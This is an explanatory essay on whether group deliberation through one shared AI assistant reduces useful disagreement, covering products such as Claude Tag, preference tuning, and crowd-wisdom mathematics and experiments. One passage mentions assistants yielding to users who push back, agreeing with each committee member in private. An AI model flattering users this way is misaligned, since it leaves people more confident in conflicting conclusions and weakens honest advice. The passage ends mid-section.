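# Does group deliberation through one shared AI assistant erase useful disagreement?

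## What a shared assistant is, and the argument that it narrows a group's thinking

A shared assistant is an AI that all members of a group use, either together in one conversation or each in private. These assistants are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, and since 2025 several software companies have added them to the chat programs teams already use. People who study group judgment disagree about the likely result. Some expect homogenization, meaning that people's views or writing become more alike, and expect the group to lose objections it needed to hear. Others point out that groups without an assistant already make poor use of their objections.

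Suppose a hiring committee of three is choosing between two candidates in a chat channel that includes an AI assistant. The first member prefers Candidate A, who has published more. The second prefers Candidate B, because she thinks the department needs a good teacher more than another prolific author. The third has heard from a former colleague that A abandoned two projects halfway, but has not mentioned it yet. Someone asks the assistant to compare the candidates. It has only the application files, so it posts a comparison that puts A ahead, and the third member, who was never quite sure of the story, keeps quiet. If the assistant had instead asked how the two candidates work with other people, the story would probably have come out.

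Disagreement is useful when it carries information about the right answer, as the third member's story does, or about values the group should consider, as the second member's concern for teaching does. If two members disagree only because one of them misread a date, the group loses nothing when the disagreement disappears.

### Three ways to share an assistant

Discussions of "AI in group decisions" often conflate three arrangements. In one, each member privately consults the same model before the meeting and arrives with a half-formed opinion. Members don't see each other's questions or the model's answers to them. Slackbot, an assistant in the workplace chat program Slack, works privately in this way (Fortune, 2026).

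That rival was Claude Tag, which puts a single assistant, Anthropic's Claude, into the group's own conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude in each Slack channel, which everyone there can address and whose work anyone can see and continue. With its "ambient" setting on, it also posts unprompted. At first, a small classifier decided from each new message alone whether Claude should act. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), the model has used context from the whole channel to choose among four actions: a short reply, a longer piece of work in a thread, an addition to work already under way, or silence. Anthropic grades these choices on principles such as how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it and whether a person is better placed to answer. The principles it names do not include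 whether a minority in the channel has been heard.

OpenAI tried the same arrangement earlier, with the group chats announced in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). A user could invite up to twenty people, and the model followed the conversation and replied when the context seemed to call for it. OpenAI recommended the chats for group decisions and for "settling a friendly debate with an impartial referee". It began winding them down on July 9, 2026, to keep ChatGPT simpler, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Microsoft has a similar feature in public preview that lets people add its Copilot assistant to a group chat in Teams. According to Microsoft, Copilot's answers there draw on the documents and messages open to whoever asks, so two members who ask the same question in the same chat can get different answers.

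An assistant can also draft the group's conclusion. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a Slack thread of more than fifteen messages at Anthropic, with some tension over what a sales representative needed and whether the existing technical material was enough. Hema Thanki, of the product marketing team, asked Claude to read the thread and write the document without first trying to settle this with her colleagues, and had a two-page draft in about two minutes. She then noticed that a truncated thread had skewed the framing, and pasted in the fuller context. The document went through four versions in 45 minutes. The stakes were low, and Thanki caught the problem. In a citizens' panel, the draft would be a consensus statement, meant to express what the whole group can endorse, and members whose remarks had been left out would have to notice the omission themselves.

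One product can cover all of these arrangements. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* describes a Claude that everyone in a channel shares and can also message privately. Microsoft offers a Facilitator agent for meetings that takes notes, records decisions and can "pressure-test the main points". The arrangements still need separate treatment because disagreement can disappear at different points. Private consultation may align members before anyone has spoken, and nobody in the room can see that it has, whereas members can at least challenge a post in the channel.

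### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text by having it predict each next token, then adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual token becomes slightly more probable. To write an answer, the trained model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The draw is usually partly random, so two people who ask the same question seldom get the same words. But both answers are drawn from the same probability distribution, so if the model gives a claim a high probability, both people will probably read it.

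A model fresh from this process continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests with good replies (instruction tuning), then train it to give answers that human raters, or models of them, prefer (preference tuning). In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the larger the predicted share of raters who would choose the higher-scoring answer. Developers then adjust the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

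Tuning can make an answer that a minority prefers very rare. Suppose that before tuning a model gives answers X and Y equally often, and that 60 percent of raters prefer X. The usual reward model scores X above Y by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If tuning then finds the exact optimum, the odds of X over Y become 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1, the tuned model gives X 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters' split. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the answer that 40 percent of raters preferred appears in fewer than 2 percent of replies. Real training only approximates the optimum, but with a weak penalty it still tends to make the minority's answer rarer than its share of raters.

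*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), the fullest statement of the worry about sameness, argues that the narrowing begins with next-token prediction itself, which favors probable continuations and smooths over outliers. The training text over-represents English-speaking, well-off populations of the Global North, so the center that models pull toward is skewed toward those groups. (A journal version followed in March 2026, which Grimmett describes as an opinion paper.) However, a model that predicted its training text perfectly, and sampled from its probabilities without alteration, would reproduce rare views about as often as they occur in that text. The narrowing therefore has to come from what the text leaves out, from tuning, from settings that favor the most likely tokens, and from the fact that a user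 normally reads one answer rather than a hundred.

### The argument in five premises

"How large language models can reshape collective intelligence", a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Jason Burton and 27 colleagues, gave an early and broad account of how these models could help or harm group thinking. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, models can translate, help people write, speed up the search for ideas, summarize differing opinions and find consensus. But models learn from what is online, where minority views may be scarce. Burton explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever* that they may overlook those views or stress the most common ones, and so create "a false sense of agreement".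 Members may still disagree but stop saying so, because each believes that everyone else has settled the question.

The worry becomes easier to test as a chain of five premises:

1. Groups judge better when their members' errors do not coincide.
2. One assistant gives all its users similar content, with the same errors in it.
3. Users take this content over into what they write and believe.
4. The group's discussion therefore contains less useful disagreement.
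5. The group therefore decides worse.

If one member of a group guesses too high and another too low, their average can be closer to the truth than either guess, but if everyone guesses too high, the average will be too high as well. Ideally, members' errors are independent, meaning that one person's error gives no clue to another's. Colleagues who trained in the same field and read the same news are not fully independent even without an assistant, so the argument depends on how much a shared assistant increases the correlation between their errors.

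Users of a single model all draw on the same parameters, so they can be expected to encounter some of the same errors, but the answers they get also depend heavily on what they type and which files the assistant can read. The second member of the hiring committee, who asks about teaching, will get a different emphasis from the first, who asks about publications. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, extends the claim of shared errors to groups whose members use rival products. In Spiro's account, harm requires that models err systematically, that their errors correlate across companies "so that switching providers does not restore diversity", and that people absorb those errors. Spiro found strongly correlated errors in three companies' models but did not detect that a community of expert forecasters had absorbed them, though the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

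People absorb a model's errors partly out of convenience. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that two people who disagree can each move toward the other, whereas a user has little power to shift a model and so does most of the adjusting. This argument has some merit, but it leaves out how readily many assistants give way to a user who pushes back. An assistant that agreed with each committee member in private would send all three into the meeting more confident of conflicting conclusions, which is a different problem from the narrowing the argument predicts.

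Sourati and colleagues also describe a loop in which people adopt a model's phrasing and framing and carry them into the shared body of text. But similar sentences are weak evidence of a poorer discussion. A member may borrow the assistant's wording and keep her own conviction, and some of the differences that disappear will be mistakes, such as misread dates. To establish the fourth premise, a study has to show that the group lost facts or values it would otherwise have had available.

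Less disagreement doesn't always mean worse decisions. If the assistant is right more often than the members are, each member gains from listening to it, and that gain can outweigh the lost independence. Sourati and colleagues counter this with work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that decision-makers can do worse collectively when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it would serve any one of them better than their own judgment. Their model has separate firms competing for the same applicants, which is quite different from one committee making one choice. A more accurate assistant also doesn't settle disputes over values, such as how to weigh teaching against publications.

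### The case that an assistant brings disagreement out

All five premises compare the group that has an assistant with a group that voices and weighs its disagreements, but real groups often do neither. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, list common failures: a few voices dominate, members lose track of too many facts, and the group reaches premature consensus, agreeing before it has heard the information its members hold. Their most serious example is the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, which found that several US agencies each held clues to the plot, but a culture of restricting information kept any of them from putting the clues together. Psychologists reproduce this problem on a small scale with hidden profiles, tasks in which a group can find the best option only if members share facts that each holds alone. The third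 member's story about Candidate A is such a fact, and the group could have missed it even without an assistant.

As a remedy, Córdova and colleagues propose a facilitator, an assistant (or a person) that manages a discussion by summarizing, prompting and questioning, without supplying the answer. Theirs had three interventions, one for each cause of failure. It summarized when there were many facts to track, prompted members who had gone quiet, and played devil's advocate when the group agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. It had no access to the ratings of the job candidates in the experiment, so it had no ranking of its own to spread. This answers the strongest part of the second premise, and facilitated groups chose the right candidate more often than groups left to themselves. The researchers contrast this design with systems in which a model drafts a consensus statement for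 the group to approve, which puts the model's wording directly into the result.

An assistant may also help a group hear from people it would otherwise overlook. The help with translation and writing that Burton and colleagues describe matters most to a member who has an objection but cannot phrase it well in the language of the meeting. In an example Anthropic invented, one engineer posts a theory about a bug, another posts relevant evidence, neither has time to follow it up, and Claude opens a thread that connects the two. Anthropic is illustrating its own product here, and the two engineers have information that fits together, which is an easier case than two people who want different things.

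A group may also have little independence left to lose. Spiro found that the models erred on much the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed, though the comparison covered only five topics. If models have mostly inherited the errors of the people who wrote their training text, an assistant brings fewer new errors into a committee than the argument implies. Spiro draws a gloomier conclusion from the same finding. People with a biased first guess might have met a colleague who disagreed, but if they ask a model first, they get their own bias back from what looks like an outside source. Which effect occurs depends on whether members consult the assistant instead of one another or as well as one another.

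Facilitation can still cause steering, a shift in what the group decides that comes from the assistant, whether or not anyone intended it. Even an assistant with no view on the candidates can steer, because summarizing means leaving something out and prompting one member means choosing who speaks next. Córdova and colleagues also warn that groups may rely on the assistant too much, withdraw from the decision or converge too easily, and that a group used to such help might lose the ability to organize itself. Another problem is that commercial products are rarely limited to facilitation. In the hiring committee's channel, the same assistant that could have asked about the candidates' colleagues will rank the candidates for anyone who asks.

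## Why independent errors make groups accurate

The argument against a shared assistant assumes that a group judges better when its members make different errors. Mathematicians have studied this idea since the eighteenth century, and their results let us weigh what members gain from good advice against what the group loses when everyone takes the same advice. In the simplest model, a shared assistant helps small groups and harms large ones, but the size at which the harm begins depends heavily on the assumptions.

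### Independence, diversity and disagreement

Independence is a property of people's errors. Diversity of opinion is how far apart their views on a question are, and disagreement is the part of that spread they express in discussion. The three often occur together, but they don't have to. Ten good thermometers in one room have independent errors and still give readings within a fraction of a degree of each other. Two pundits who contradict each other about every election are not independent, because one is right exactly when the other is wrong. And ten colleagues can give widely scattered estimates of a project's cost that are all too low because they all read the same optimistic brief.

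Independent errors don't require independent opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?* that competent jurors' verdicts should be correlated, because each juror responds to whether the defendant did it. If one juror votes guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so a second juror is more likely to vote guilty too. Condorcet's result, described below, requires only that once you know the truth, knowing one juror's verdict doesn't help you predict another's.

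Agreement can be evidence of shared errors only when there is more of it than independent advisers would produce. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers split. If each of twenty advisers is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers take each side about 61 percent of the time. If a panel splits much less often than this, the questions may have been easy or its members may differ in skill. If neither explains the gap, its members probably share errors.

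### The ox and the jury

The best-known example of an accurate crowd comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analyzed the 787 legible cards. Some entrants were butchers and farmers, and others probably relied on hearsay and fancy. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the reported weight was 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found copying errors in both numbers. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, which was also the mean guess.

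The individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the average was far closer to the true weight than a typical guess. Galton noted that the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". If the entrants' errors were independent and centered on the true weight, the average of 787 guesses would typically miss by about 2 pounds (62 divided by the square root of 787). If the errors of any two entrants had a correlation of only 0.1, the typical miss would rise to about 20 pounds. One contest isn't enough to tell which case describes the Plymouth crowd, because the average of correlated guesses can also land near the true weight by chance.

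In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half and independent of the others. Then the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). With three members who are each right 70 percent of the time, all three are right in 34.3 percent of cases and exactly two in 44.1 percent, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven members it is right 92 percent of the time, and with 101 it is practically never wrong. If the other members copy the first, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, whatever the group's size.

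### Page's identity

For numerical guesses, an equation popularized by Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, relates the crowd's error to the spread of its guesses:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose three colleagues guess that a project will take 40, 52 and 64 weeks, and it takes 50. Their mean guess is 52, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The members' squared errors are 100, 4 and 196, which average 100. The squared distances of their guesses from 52 are 144, 0 and 144, so the variance is 96. Subtracting the variance from the members' average squared error gives the crowd's squared error, 4.

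The proof is short, and *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) sets it out for forecasts made by AI agents. Each person's error is the crowd's error plus the difference between that person's guess and the crowd's guess. Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone shows that the average squared error equals the crowd's squared error plus the variance of the guesses. The cross term disappears because differences from a mean add up to zero. This is algebra, so it holds for any set of guesses. In Galton's data, the average squared error and the variance are both about 3,800, and the difference between them, which is the crowd's squared error, is zero.

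Machine-learning researchers call the same equation the ambiguity decomposition. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), an average improves on its typical member exactly to the extent that the members disagree, and this also holds for a family of other error measures.

More diversity doesn't necessarily mean less error, because the average individual error can rise along with the diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this point in criticizing Page for inferring that it does. If the third colleague guesses 94 weeks instead of 64, the variance rises from 96 to 536, but the average individual error rises from 100 to 680, and the crowd's squared error rises from 4 to 144. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the identity guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average of its members'.

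Suppose the three colleagues consult an assistant and all settle on 58 weeks. Two of them have moved closer to the truth, and the average individual squared error has fallen from 100 to 64. But the crowd's squared error has risen from 4 to 64. If they had all settled on 52 instead, their disagreement would also have disappeared, but the crowd's squared error would have stayed at 4. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the identity before and after people influence one another, so the change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in variance. In the case of 58 weeks, −36 = 60 − 96. An experiment that measures only whether individuals improved, or only whether their answers became more alike, therefore can't show whether the group improved.

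### How many independent judges a group is worth

Page's identity describes one question after the fact. To know how a group will do over many questions, we need the correlation between its members' errors. Suppose that each of n judges has errors that average zero and have variance v, and that every pair of judges has error correlation r, so that the covariance of their errors is rv. The variance of the sum of their errors is then nv, for the judges singly, plus n(n − 1)rv, for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

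v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n = rv + (1 − r)v / n

The second term on the right shrinks as the group grows, but the first does not. If the judges also share a constant bias, such as a habit of guessing 20 pounds too high, the square of that bias adds a third term, which does not shrink either.

A group of m fully independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of judges:

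m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

However large the group becomes, m stays below 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, ten people are equivalent to 5.3 independent judges, a hundred are equivalent to 9.2, and no group can exceed ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and finds them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) applies the same ceiling to AI agents that debate. It estimates the correlation before any agent has read another's answer, so the debate itself isn't needed for the estimate. Negative correlation is even better than independence, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

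### One assistant, consulted by everyone

Suppose everyone in a group takes advice from the same assistant. Each person's own error has variance 100 and is independent of everyone else's. The assistant's error has variance 25, so it is as accurate as the average of four people's estimates. Everyone gets the same answer from the assistant and gives it half the weight in their final estimate, and the group then averages those estimates.

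Each person's final error is half their own error plus half the assistant's. Halving an error divides its variance by four, so the person's own error contributes 25 and the assistant's contributes 6.25. The total variance is 31.25, less than a third of the original 100, so each person has good reason to value the assistant's help.

When the group averages its answers, the personal part shrinks and the assistant's part doesn't, because it is the same in every answer. The variance of the group's average is 25/n + 6.25, whereas without the assistant it would be 100/n. For ten people it falls from 10 to 8.75, a modest improvement. For a hundred people it rises from 1 to 6.5. Any two members now share 6.25 of their 31.25, which makes their error correlation 0.2, and at that correlation a hundred people are worth about 4.8 independent ones. (Each of those 4.8 is an assisted person, who is more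 accurate than before. The group does as well as about 15 independent people without an assistant.)

The assistant stops helping at the group size n where 100/n = 25/n + 6.25, so 75/n = 6.25 and n = 12. It therefore makes a committee of seven more accurate but a panel of fifty less accurate.

The break-even size has a simple general form. If people's own errors have variance v, the assistant's error has variance a, and everyone gives it weight w, the group's variance is (1 − w)²v/n + w²a. This equals v/n when

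n = (v/a) × (2/w − 1)

The table gives the break-even size when people's own errors have variance 100. Smaller groups do better with the assistant, and larger ones without it.

| Weight given to the assistant | Assistant's variance 100 (as good as one person) | Variance 25 (as good as four people) | Variance 4 (as good as 25 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 76 | 475 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 28 | 175 |
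| 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 75 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 25 |

A group should therefore give the assistant less weight than a person working alone should. A person working alone should weight each source by its accuracy, which here means giving the assistant a weight of 0.8 and reduces the person's error variance to 20. If ten people do this, the variance of their average is 16.4, compared with 10 if they had never consulted the assistant. The best weight for the average of ten people is 4/14, or about 0.29, which gives a variance of 7.1. For a hundred people, the best weight is about 0.04, which gives a variance of 0.96, slightly better than the 1 they would have reached without the assistant. Under these assumptions, an assistant always improves the group's accuracy if the group counts it as a single source. It does harm when a hundred people each include the same answer in their estimates,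 so that the group counts it a hundred times.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, offers a correction for the same problem. The organizer collects everyone's forecasts before and after they see the AI's, then moves the final average toward or away from the initial one, depending on how over- or underrepresented the AI's forecast is. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected average was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone. Abels and Lenaerts, in *Wisdom from Diversity*, also found that crowds that mixed people and models improved performance on a task with headlines, where the models were more accurate than people but more likely to make the same mistakes as one another.

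Another way to count the AI once is to have a person and an AI judge separately, then have a second person decide where they differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested this across ten datasets and found it more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The gain came mostly because people who had already chosen seldom switched to the AI's answer, even when it was correct, whereas a second person who judged independently tended to side with it. The AI was right 77 percent of the time, so the people who seldom switched gave it too little weight, unlike the group in the example above, which gives it too much.

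### When people already share errors

The example assumes that people's errors are independent, which is rarely true. Spiro cites earlier work that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. In Kohli's data, ten labels drawn from a pool of a hundred human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies slightly lower correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. However, Kohli treated the majority answer of those hundred annotators as correct, so mistakes that most of them made were not counted as errors, and the true correlation is probably higher.

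Even a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors reverses the result for large groups. Without the assistant, the variance of the average is 10 + 90/n, which never falls below 10. If everyone gives the assistant half the weight, and its errors are independent of theirs, the variance is 8.75 + 22.5/n. This is lower at every group size, so there is no break-even point. The assistant does harm only when the unassisted group is more accurate than twelve independent judges, and at a correlation of 0.1 no group is more accurate than ten. At a correlation of 0.05, the break-even size is about 29 people, compared with 12 when errors are independent.

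But the assistant can still make a large group less accurate if it learned its errors from people, as Spiro's comparison with human forecasters suggests. Suppose the assistant's variance of 25 consists of the error that people already share, with variance 10, and an error of its own, with variance 15. Everyone's answer then contains the full shared error, half from their own judgment and half from the assistant. The variance of the group's average becomes 13.75 + 22.5/n, so there is again a break-even size, 18 people, above which the assistant makes the group less accurate. For a large group, an assistant with human biases is worse than an equally accurate one whose errors are unrelated to people's, because it can't offset the errors people share.

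The assistant may also be so accurate that the group has little to add. If individual errors have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the error variance of the group's average stays above 10, however large the group. Its members would do better to copy an assistant with an error variance of 5 than to average their own guesses. The models that Spiro tested were less accurate than the crowd. On 568 forecasting questions, the community on the platform Metaculus had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) of 0.084, while the best of the three models scored 0.161. Those models date from around 2024 and are much weaker than today's, so this result is weak evidence about whether the crowd would still be more accurate now.

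In the *Ai-augmented Predictions* experiment, people who forecast with a strong language model were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than people who used a weaker one that gave no specific forecasts. The researchers also tested whether the help made the crowd worse by reducing the variety of predictions, and found no consistent evidence that it did. The formulas allow for this result in several ways. For example, participants may have given the assistant little weight or shared many errors before they consulted it.

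The original example also assumes that the assistant gives everyone the same answer. If only half of the assistant's error variance is common to all its answers and the rest differs from user to user, the break-even group size rises from 12 to 23.

The model also assumes that the group averages its members' answers without discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that deliberation also makes people more alike, because each learns what the others know. But each person then judges from a wider range of sources. The formulas include the increase in correlation, but they capture the benefit of wider sources only if each person's own variance falls. They also don't apply to disputes over values, such as the hiring committee's dispute over teaching, because these have no correct answer.

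### Common causes and opinion leaders

Members of a group may share many influences besides an assistant. Jurors hear the same witnesses, sit in the same hot courtroom and often speak the same language, and each of these common causes can lead them to make the same errors. If a common cause were enough to make Condorcet's theorem inapplicable, the theorem would hardly ever have applied to real groups.

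Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by asking whether jurors err independently given the whole problem, meaning the truth and every influence the jurors share, rather than given the truth alone. Jurors who don't affect one another's votes usually err independently in this sense. But a problem defined this way can be misleading. If a team of doctors all rely on a pregnancy test that gives a false negative, they will probably all be wrong, and asking more doctors makes a wrong majority more likely.

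Their theorem covers a mixture of such problems. Suppose each person is as likely to be right on an easy problem as to be wrong on a hard one, and that this probability is above one half. As long as easy problems outnumber hard ones, larger groups are more reliable, but the majority's chance of being right approaches the share of easy problems instead of certainty. For example, suppose 80 percent of problems are easy, and each person is right 80 percent of the time on those and 20 percent of the time on the rest. One person is then right 68 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three 74 percent, and the majority in a very large group 80 percent. Larger groups are more accurate here even though any two people's errors are correlated at about 0.26. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that the result is fragile. If people are only slightly better than chance on easy problems but nearly always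 wrong on hard ones, a larger group can do worse even though most problems are easy.

Philosophers have argued over the special case of an opinion leader whom many voters follow. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that if most people follow one leader blindly, the majority is no wiser than the leader. David Estlund argued in 1994 that deferring to a leader need not violate independence and can even make voters more competent. Both positions can be right. Across many questions, the followers' errors are correlated, because they are all more likely to err when the leader is wrong. But given what the leader said on a particular question, each follower can still decide independently whether to copy. The requirement that is harder to meet is that followers remain more likely to be right than wrong when the leader is wrong.

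Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, put an AI in the leader's place. Each person forms an opinion, then sees the AI's and copies it with a fixed probability. Suppose there are two options, each person alone is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and people copy it half the time. A majority vote among three people is then right 87 percent of the time, up from 78 percent without the AI. With eleven people, accuracy drops slightly, from 92 to 91 percent, and with 101 it drops from near certainty to 90 percent. When the AI is wrong, each person is right only 35 percent of the time, so the majority of a large group is nearly always wrong too.

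If people copied the AI less than about 29 percent of the time, each would still be right more often than not when the AI was wrong, and a large enough group would outvote the error. In an example from Karge and colleagues, fifty people choose among three options, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and each person copies it with a probability of 5 percent. Copying raises the guaranteed minimum chance that the group chooses correctly from 79 to 83 percent. This doesn't establish that the group's actual chance improved. If the two wrong options are equally attractive, that chance is close to 99 percent with or without the AI.

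## Which disagreements are useful, and when groups make use of them

The formulas for averages and votes depend only on the answers people give. If one colleague expects a project to take 40 weeks and another expects 64, the variance is the same whether the second knows about a late delivery or misread the plan. The colleagues can find out which by talking. Psychologists have studied for decades how often groups manage this, almost always without AI, and their results are the baseline for judging whether an assistant helps.

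### Four kinds of disagreement

People may disagree because they know different facts. On the hiring committee, only one member has heard that Candidate A abandoned two projects. People may also apply different methods to the same facts. One member judges research by reading the papers and another by counting citations. Each method misses different things, so a gap between the results is a reason to look closer. A disagreement over values can remain even when everyone has the same facts and trusts the same methods, as with the member who puts teaching first. All three kinds of disagreement are useful. The rest come from misunderstanding or noise, as when someone misreads a date or gives a score of six that would have been a seven on another day. A group can usually clear these up without losing anything useful.

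Real disagreements often mix these kinds. Two members who disagree about hiring A may differ over how likely A is to abandon another project, which is a matter of fact. Or they may agree that the chance is one in four but differ over whether that risk is acceptable, which is a matter of values. Asking each for a probability would show which kind of disagreement they have.

A group learns more from an objection when the person raising it rarely objects without good reason. Suppose half of all plans have a serious flaw, and a colleague objects to 80 percent of the flawed plans and 20 percent of the sound ones. When she objects, the chance that the plan is flawed rises from 50 to 80 percent. If she objected to every plan, the chance would stay at 50 percent.

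A mistaken objection is harder to classify because it can still be useful. Suppose a committee member objects that Candidate A plagiarized an article, having confused A with someone of the same name. The others check A's file and notice that two of the listed publications never appeared. The objection was a misunderstanding and carried no information about A, but it helped the committee by prompting a search. The value of such a search depends on whether there is anything to find and how much time and effort it takes. If an assistant had corrected the member in private, it would have been right about the plagiarism, but the committee would not have found out about the publications.

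Noise is a hard case too. The random error in a visitor's guess at the weight of Galton's ox carries no information, but the guess itself usually carries some. So a group that plans to average should keep everyone's guess, errors included, until it has the average. Even the misread date may be worth mentioning if the announcement was ambiguous, because applicants may have misread it too.

### When people see one another's estimates

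The best-known evidence that social influence harms a crowd's judgment is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich formed twelve groups of twelve and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat in an isolated cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

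Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometer, but the students' first guesses averaged 2,644 because a few were wrong by orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore worked with logarithms and took the geometric mean, which was 132 for this question, as the crowd's answer. When students saw one another's answers, their estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the crowd's error fell only slightly, and not significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, so an outsider who relied on that range was more likely to be wrong.

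By Page's identity, if the variance falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. Farrell's later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that it had. Seeing the others' answers made the typical student more accurate, but someone who averaged all twelve answers gained almost nothing and saw more agreement than the group's accuracy justified.

A larger experiment, which Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017, gave a more favorable result. As Becker (2018) describes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, they asked 1,360 people recruited online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the candies in a jar. Everyone answered three times. In thirteen decentralized networks of forty people, all participants had the same number of connections, and between answers they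 saw the average answer of the people connected to them. In thirteen centralized networks, one randomly chosen person had many more connections than the others. Control groups saw no one else's answers.

In the decentralized networks, the spread of the answers fell by 43 percent, but the average individual error fell by 23 percent and the error of the group's mean by 10 percent. The control groups' means did not improve. In the centralized networks, the error of the mean fell by 43 percent when the central person's first guess pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away.

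Becker explains the gain with a simple rule for how people revise:

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the neighbors' estimates

Suppose three people guess 90, 100 and 170, the truth is 100, and each sees the average of the other two. If everyone gives their own guess half the weight (α = 0.5), the new estimates are 112.5, 115 and 132.5, and the mean stays at 120. If the person who guessed 100 keeps that guess while the others revise as before, the mean falls to 115. Convergence improves the group's average only if the more accurate people move less, as they did in the experiment. People with larger first errors revised more, even after Becker controlled for how far their guesses were from their neighbors' guesses, though the correlation was modest (0.25). The mean improved more in groups where this tendency was stronger.

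Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. An assistant that everyone consults is at the center of the group's network. However, Becker and colleagues put a randomly chosen participant at the center, someone on average no better than anyone else, whereas an assistant may have far more information than the people consulting it.

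Centralization can't explain why the students in Zurich failed to improve, because each of them had an equal place in the group. Becker's explanation is that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size. The shape of the first guesses matters as well, as Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found when they reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. In their model, one person has extra influence ω, and the group's estimate is

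ω × that person's estimate + (1 − ω) × the average of everyone's estimates

Suppose five people guess 100, 120, 150, 180 and 2,000, and the truth is 200. The one wild guess raises the average to 510. If one person's guess gets an extra third of the weight in the group's estimate, the estimate falls to between 373 and 400 when that person is any of the first four, and rises to about 1,007 when it is the person who guessed 2,000. A leader chosen at random therefore usually helps here. In the reanalysis, centralized influence reduced error when the first guesses had a long tail like this one, and decentralized influence did better when the guesses were spread more evenly. An assistant that talked people out of wild guesses would help for the same reason as the leader, but in this example the group could do better by taking the median, which is 150.

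None of this helps when most of a crowd's members are biased in the same direction. Madirolas and de Polavieja note in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) that people who learn others' estimates typically move toward the more common values, so a biased crowd's estimates cluster more tightly around a wrong value.

### When people talk

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk, so they could explain their numbers as well as exchange them. They asked 5,180 people at a live event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first wrote down their answers alone. The audience then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

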